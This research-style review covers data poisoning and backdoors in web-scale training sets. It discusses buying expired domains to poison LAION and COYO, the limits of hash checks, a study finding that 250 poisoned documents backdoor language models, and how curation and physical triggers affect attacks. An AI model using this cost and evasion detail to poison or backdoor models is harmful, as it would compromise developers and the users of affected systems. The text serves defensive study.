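Domain names expire when their owners stop paying for them, and anyone can then buy them. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) checked the domains in ten datasets in 2022 and priced the expired ones. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M (about 41,000) or COYO-700M (about 75,000).

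The table shows what a larger budget would have bought. The figures for $1,000 are lower bounds.

| Dataset | Images | On expired domains | Share for $1,000 | Images for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2,323 million | 0.29% | 0.01% | 232,000 |
| COYO-700M | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% | 747,000 |
| LAION-400M | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% | 204,000 |
| Conceptual 12M | 12 million | 1.19% | 0.12% | 14,000 |
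| CC3M | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% | 2,600 |

None of these purchases reaches the 0.5% poison rate common in laboratory tests. To reach it in LAION-400M, an attacker would need about 70% of all the images on expired domains, and some of those domains aren't for sale. In LAION-2B-en, an attacker couldn't reach it by buying expired domains.

The buyer of a domain can't change the captions, because they are part of the published list. This limit doesn't matter if the developer trains on images alone.

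The attack affects only developers who download the images after the attacker buys the expired domains. To find out whether anyone was still downloading them, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains per dataset and logged the requests. By a conservative count, they could have poisoned more than 800 downloads. Even a new dataset can be vulnerable, because domains can expire while it is being collected. COYO-700M took almost a year to collect, and on the day it came out, an attacker could have bought domains hosting 0.1% of its images for $1,000.

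### What maintainers have done since

The proposed fix is for the maintainer to publish a cryptographic hash of each image, a short code computed from the file that changes if the file changes at all. The download tool then discards any image whose hash doesn't match. After Carlini and colleagues contacted them, the maintainers of six datasets, including CC3M, Conceptual 12M and LAION-400M, published hashes. The researchers also added an option to check hashes to img2dataset, which made about three quarters of the requests they had logged.

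LAION (2024), the nonprofit behind several of these datasets, computed its hashes in March 2023 in response to the study. It used them again for Re-LAION-5B, a cleaned list of 5.5 billion links released in August 2024. LAION describes them as MD5 hashes, an older type than the SHA-256 hashes that Carlini and colleagues mention, but it is still impractical to replace someone else's image without changing its MD5 hash.

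DataComp CommonPool, a 2023 set of 12.8 billion image-text pairs, also consists of links, but according to *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), its metadata includes image hashes. Three other datasets that came out after the first version of Carlini and colleagues' paper had no hashes. The maintainers of *Public Domain 12M* (2024) store the images themselves, which removes the problem of changing links. They can do so because the images are in the public domain, unlike most images on the web.

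A strict hash check rejects any image that a website has resized or recompressed, which happens often. Of CC3M's 3.3 million original images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. The check would therefore discard 62% of the images that remained, nearly all of them presumably harmless, so developers have a good reason to leave it off. A perceptual hash, which tolerates small changes, would keep more images, but an attacker can design a poisoned image to match the original's perceptual hash.

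Hashes also don't protect against images poisoned before the maintainer first collected them. An attacker can post altered photographs and wait for a crawler to collect them. This is less reliable than buying a listed domain, since the attacker has to guess which pages the crawl will cover, but it also works against developers who collect their own images. Carlini and colleagues see no simple fix for general web crawls, which have no trusted original to compare against.

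### Does the share or the number matter?

A poison rate of 0.5% means about 650 images in ImageNet-100, 710,000 in a set of 142 million and 5 million in a set of a billion. Poisoning therefore gets harder as collections grow if success depends on the share of poisoned images, but a few hundred might be enough for a collection of any size if it depends on their absolute number.

For language models, the number of poisoned documents seems to matter. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They poisoned the training data with 100, 250 or 500 documents in which gibberish follows a trigger phrase.

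With 250 poisoned documents, language models of every size tested learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, but 100 documents weren't enough. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the poisons made up only 0.00016% of its training text, compared with 0.0035% for the smallest.

Similar evidence exists for CLIP, which trains an image encoder and a text encoder together so that a picture and its caption get similar features. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021) reports that 300 poisoned image-caption pairs had about the same effect in datasets of 50,000 to 3 million pairs. With 75 poisoned pairs, the effect weakened once the dataset exceeded a million pairs, so the number needed may rise somewhat with dataset size. These tests measured how similar the trigger makes the features of different images, which is related to attack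 success rate but not the same.

*ToxicTextCLIP* (2025) instead kept the share of poisons fixed. As the dataset grew, attack success rose quickly and then leveled off, as it would if attacks needed a minimum number of poisons. In tests on supervised image classifiers, *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020) kept the share at 1% and found no consistent trend as the dataset grew.

Carlini and colleagues also tested poisoning at web scale by replacing 1,000 images (0.00025%) in their own copy of LAION-400M. The resulting CLIP model misclassified a chosen photograph as intended in 60% of cases. In a similar test, poisoning caused a chosen photograph to be flagged as unsafe more than 90% of the time. Both attacks targeted particular photographs and relied on existing captions, so they don't show that a trigger would work in an encoder trained on images alone.

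### The missing test for image-only encoders

No one seems to have tested an image-only encoder by keeping the number of poisons fixed and adding more clean images of the same categories. The closest evidence is the Rottweiler test by Saha and colleagues, in which about the same number of poisons worked far less well with the full ImageNet than with ImageNet-100. But the full ImageNet also has ten times as many categories, including many similar dog breeds, so the drop doesn't show that the number of poisons needed grows in proportion to the dataset.

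Results for CLIP may not carry over to encoders trained without captions, because a caption can name the target category directly. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) reports that adding a patch to 0.01% of the images and giving them false captions produced a 100% attack success rate on a ResNet-50. When the patch appeared only on images whose captions already named the target, poisoning 0.07% of the images produced a 95% success rate on the ResNet-50 but only 19% on a vision transformer. An attacker without any captions may need to poison even more images.

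The share of the target category could also matter more than the share of the whole dataset. Suppose a collection of a billion images contains a million pictures of trucks. Poisoning half of the category, as in the main ImageNet-100 experiments, would take 500,000 images. Poisoning 0.5% of the collection would take 5 million, and using the same number of poisoned images as those experiments would take only 650. The largest estimate is more than 7,000 times the smallest, and we can't tell from the published experiments which is closest.

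Differences in the number of training passes make the comparison harder. The Noisy Alignment experiments made 300 passes through the data, so the encoder processed about 650 poisons roughly 195,000 times in total. He and colleagues made only about 1.4 passes when they trained MoCo on 940 million Instagram images, so 650 poisons would have appeared about 900 times. Matching the laboratory total would take about 139,000 poisons, only 0.015% of the collection.

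Other effects of scale could help the attacker. With 650 poisons among 940 million images, about one in 1,400 batches of 1,024 images would contain a poison. Poisons would rarely serve as negatives for each other, so a contrastive loss would do little to push them apart. Larger models may also learn triggers more easily. In the 2021 CLIP experiments, a model with 1 million parameters never learned the backdoor, one with 5 million sometimes did, and one with 30 million did so consistently.

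A useful experiment would start with a dataset of a few categories and add more clean pictures of each while keeping the poisons unchanged. It should also control for how many times the encoder trains on each poison. Otherwise, the attack could weaken on a larger dataset just because the encoder had fewer chances to learn the trigger.

### What curation would remove

Developers don't usually train on everything they collect. For DINOv2, released in 2023, Meta started with about 1.2 billion web images, removed near-duplicates, and searched for images that resembled those in curated datasets such as ImageNet. The resulting set had 142 million images. For DINOv3, released in 2025, Meta started with about 17 billion Instagram images. The main selection step grouped them into clusters at several levels and sampled evenly from the clusters to obtain about 1.7 billion. Meta also added some standard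 datasets and images found by a similarity search.

These steps are meant to improve data quality. There seems to be no published test of how they affect poisoned images, so we have to infer their likely effects from how they select images.

Deduplication would remove most copies of a single poisoned photograph. It would probably keep different truck photographs that share a small square, because copy detectors are designed to find copies of the same picture. It is more likely to catch composite attacks that reuse a few reference images. CorruptEncoder builds hundreds of poisons from three reference images, so a detector sensitive to copied parts might group many of them and keep one from each group. Noisy Alignment normally uses hundreds of reference images, which would make its poisons harder to group this way.

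**Retrieval** would favor poisons that still look like ordinary pictures of a category in the curated data. A truck with a small patch or a faint trigger should pass as a truck, but a composite might not, since half of it shows something else. BLTO's trigger could even make a picture more likely to be retrieved, because it can make a clean encoder's features for that picture resemble those of the target category.

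Retrieval can also concentrate the poisons. If all of them survived the reduction from 1.2 billion images to 142 million, their share would rise more than eightfold. A final rate of 0.5% would then require 710,000 poisons, or only 0.06% of the original pool. Poisoning a single category could take far fewer. If a curated dataset has 1,000 pictures of pickup trucks and the search keeps four web images for each, it adds at most 4,000 pictures of pickups. To poison half of those 4,000, an attacker would need the search to select 2,000 poisons. Since ImageNet is public, the attacker could choose photographs that closely resemble its pictures, though they would still compete with clean truck photographs from the web.

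**Clustering** could help or hurt the attacker. Sampling evenly across clusters takes a smaller share from large ones, so poisons spread among ordinary truck photographs would become rarer along with them. But if several thousand unusual composites formed their own small cluster, even sampling could keep more of them than random selection would. The same could happen if the encoder used for clustering already had a backdoor that grouped triggered images together.

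Ordinary image processing may remove faint triggers before any of these steps, though a large colored square should survive easily. JPEG files often store color at half the resolution of brightness, which removes very fine color patterns. Shrinking a large photograph also removes fine detail. CTRL relies on this kind of detail, so a poison that works when researchers add it directly to a dataset might not survive being posted online.

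### Choosing a category

The attacker also needs pictures of the target category. According to Dai and colleagues, SSL-Backdoor, CTRL, BLTO and Noisy Alignment all assume that the category is already in the pretraining data and that the attacker has some examples. Both assumptions are easy to meet for trucks or dogs, because anyone can find photographs of them online and a large web collection will certainly include others.

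Attackers have a harder time predicting which categories the final classifier will use. A company might use a general-purpose encoder to sort pictures of damaged parts, with a classifier that has no category for trucks. The trigger might still cause errors, but the attacker couldn't choose which category the classifier outputs. Attacks also tend to be less effective when the final task uses different images, as was the case for Noisy Alignment.

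Common categories are more likely to appear in the final task, but they have many clean pictures that could weaken their link with the trigger. A rare category has fewer, which may explain the strong result Tejankar and colleagues got with a dish that had no clean pictures in the pretraining set. The attacker may therefore have to choose between a category that is easy to poison and one that is likely to be useful.

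### Getting the trigger to the finished system

An attacker who uploads an image to an automated system can first add a trigger to the file, for example to get a prohibited image past a content filter. The system may crop or recompress the upload, but the attacker can often try several versions.

Triggering the backdoor through a camera is harder. CTRL and BLTO both alter the digital file, so neither would work as a sticker. A printed square could work in principle, but it would have to be large. A 50-pixel square takes up 22% of the width of a 224-pixel image. If the camera's view is 10 meters wide at the distance of the sign or vehicle carrying it, the square would have to be about 2.2 meters wide, and a 30-pixel version about 1.3 meters. A system that first crops to one object would allow a smaller sticker, but lighting, viewing angle and blur could make the trigger harder to recognize.

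If the encoder is public, an attacker may find it easier to design an adversarial perturbation for it than to poison its training data. BLTO's success on clean encoders shows how effective such a perturbation can be. Poisoning is more useful when the attacker can't obtain the encoder, or wants one simple trigger that works on many images without further computation.

### Looking for real cases

In 2023, Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack that had poisoned a web-scale dataset. They looked for signs that someone had already used expired domains this way. In CC3M, they found one domain that had changed hands and now returned different images, but its new owner was only showing advertisements. In LAION-400M, about 183 million images had changed at least slightly by August 2022, but they found no sign of an attack in the domains they checked.

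The check of LAION-400M offers limited reassurance because it covered only a sample of the changed domains, couldn't detect poisons that were online before the original collection, and included no later data. None of the attack and defense studies discussed here documents deliberate poisoning of a deployed image encoder.

The closest example of such poisoning may be an accident. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* found 798 similar pictures of birthday cakes in CC3M, all with the same caption, making up about 0.03% of the dataset. An optimization method recovered a possible trigger from a CLIP model trained on CC3M and from a public model trained on Conceptual 12M. Adding the recovered patterns to ImageNet test images gave attack success rates of 92.4% and 98.9%, respectively.

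They interpret this as an unintentional backdoor, which is plausible, but optimization can also find a pattern that fools a model without any backdoor. A better test would be to train another model without the cakes and see whether the same patterns work. Both models studied learned from captions as well as images, so the result is weak evidence about image-only encoders.

### How worried should developers be?

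The strongest reason for concern is that attackers can add images to a collection cheaply, while poisoned images are hard to find. For $60, an attacker could have placed about 41,000 images in LAION-400M, more than 60 times the number of poisoned images used in many ImageNet-100 experiments. If image encoders behave like language models, that could be far more than an attack needs. An attacker can also keep posting images for years for little money, and one poisoned encoder could affect classifiers built by many organizations.

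Laboratory results probably overstate the danger to the largest encoders. The experiments include every poisoned image in training, and they often poison a large share of the target category and train on each poisoned image hundreds of times. They also usually test the encoder on familiar categories with a digitally added trigger. Each of these conditions makes the attack easier, and a web attacker may have none of them.

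A smaller, specialized encoder may be a more realistic target. Suppose a company collects a million product photographs from online shops and trains on them for 100 passes. Poisoning 0.5% of them would take 5,000 images, which one seller could plausibly upload. The attacker could easily guess the product categories, and the final system might classify new uploads from the same sellers. This setup is much closer to the published experiments than training a general-purpose encoder on billions of images.

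### Poisoning your own dataset as a watermark

The owner of a dataset can insert as many images as they like and already knows its categories, so Dai and colleagues propose using backdoors as watermarks. The owner adds images containing a secret trigger before releasing the dataset. If a company later trains an encoder on it without permission, the owner can test whether the encoder responds to the trigger.

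The owner takes $n$ clean images from various categories and collects the model's outputs $x_1,\ldots,x_n$. Their average similarity is

$$S=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(x_i,x_j)$$

The owner then adds the trigger to the same images and computes the average again, giving $S'$. A large increase, $\Delta=S'-S$, suggests that the model learned the watermark. The model doesn't have to assign the images to the target category, so a backdoor with a low ASR can still be useful. The test can use features, class probabilities or final labels, depending on which outputs the model's owner makes available.

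Dai and colleagues tested each watermark on four encoders trained with the marked dataset and twelve trained on other data. The table compares the smallest increase in feature similarity among the marked encoders with the largest among the unmarked ones. For a watermark to be reliable, the first number must be clearly higher than the second.

| Dataset and watermark | Lowest, marked | Highest, unmarked |
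|---|---|---|
| SSL-Backdoor, CIFAR-10 | 0.054 | 0.055 |
| CTRL, CIFAR-10 | 0.007 | 0.011 |
| BLTO, CIFAR-10 | 0.074 | 0.044 |
| Noisy Alignment, CIFAR-10 | 0.136 | 0.103 |
| SSL-Backdoor, ImageNet-100 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| CTRL, ImageNet-100 | 0.000 | 0.005 |
| BLTO, ImageNet-100 | 0.110 | 0.119 |
| Noisy Alignment, ImageNet-100 | 0.144 | 0.047 |

On average, only Noisy Alignment separates the two groups on both datasets. But on CIFAR-10, CTRL and SSL-Backdoor each produced a clear signal with every method except MoCo v2, even though SSL-Backdoor's ASR was modest.

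BLTO has a more serious problem on ImageNet-100, where no single threshold can catch all four marked encoders without falsely accusing someone. Its trigger raised similarity by 0.119 in an unmarked SimCLR encoder but only 0.110 in the marked MoCo v2 encoder. This is probably another consequence of the trigger also affecting clean encoders.

Dai and colleagues recommend thresholds of 0.10 to 0.14 for BLTO on CIFAR-10. Those thresholds work for class probabilities, but when the owner tests features instead, the increases for the four marked encoders are only 0.07 to 0.13, so a threshold of 0.14 would miss all of them. The owner should therefore set the threshold using clean encoders and the same type of output. Four encoders are too few to estimate how often the method would fail in practice.

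Some watermarks survived when Dai and colleagues adapted the CIFAR-10 encoders to other tasks. Noisy Alignment's signal in the class probabilities stayed strong, while CTRL's weakened. BLTO's signal increased, but this test had no unmarked encoders for comparison, so the increase may not come from the watermark.

Noisy Alignment's joined pictures make the most reliable watermark, but they are also the easiest to notice, so anyone who steals the dataset can look for them and delete them. A thief could also dilute the watermark by mixing the marked images into a much larger collection. Dai and colleagues trained on each marked dataset by itself, so they don't show how much dilution would stop a watermark from working.
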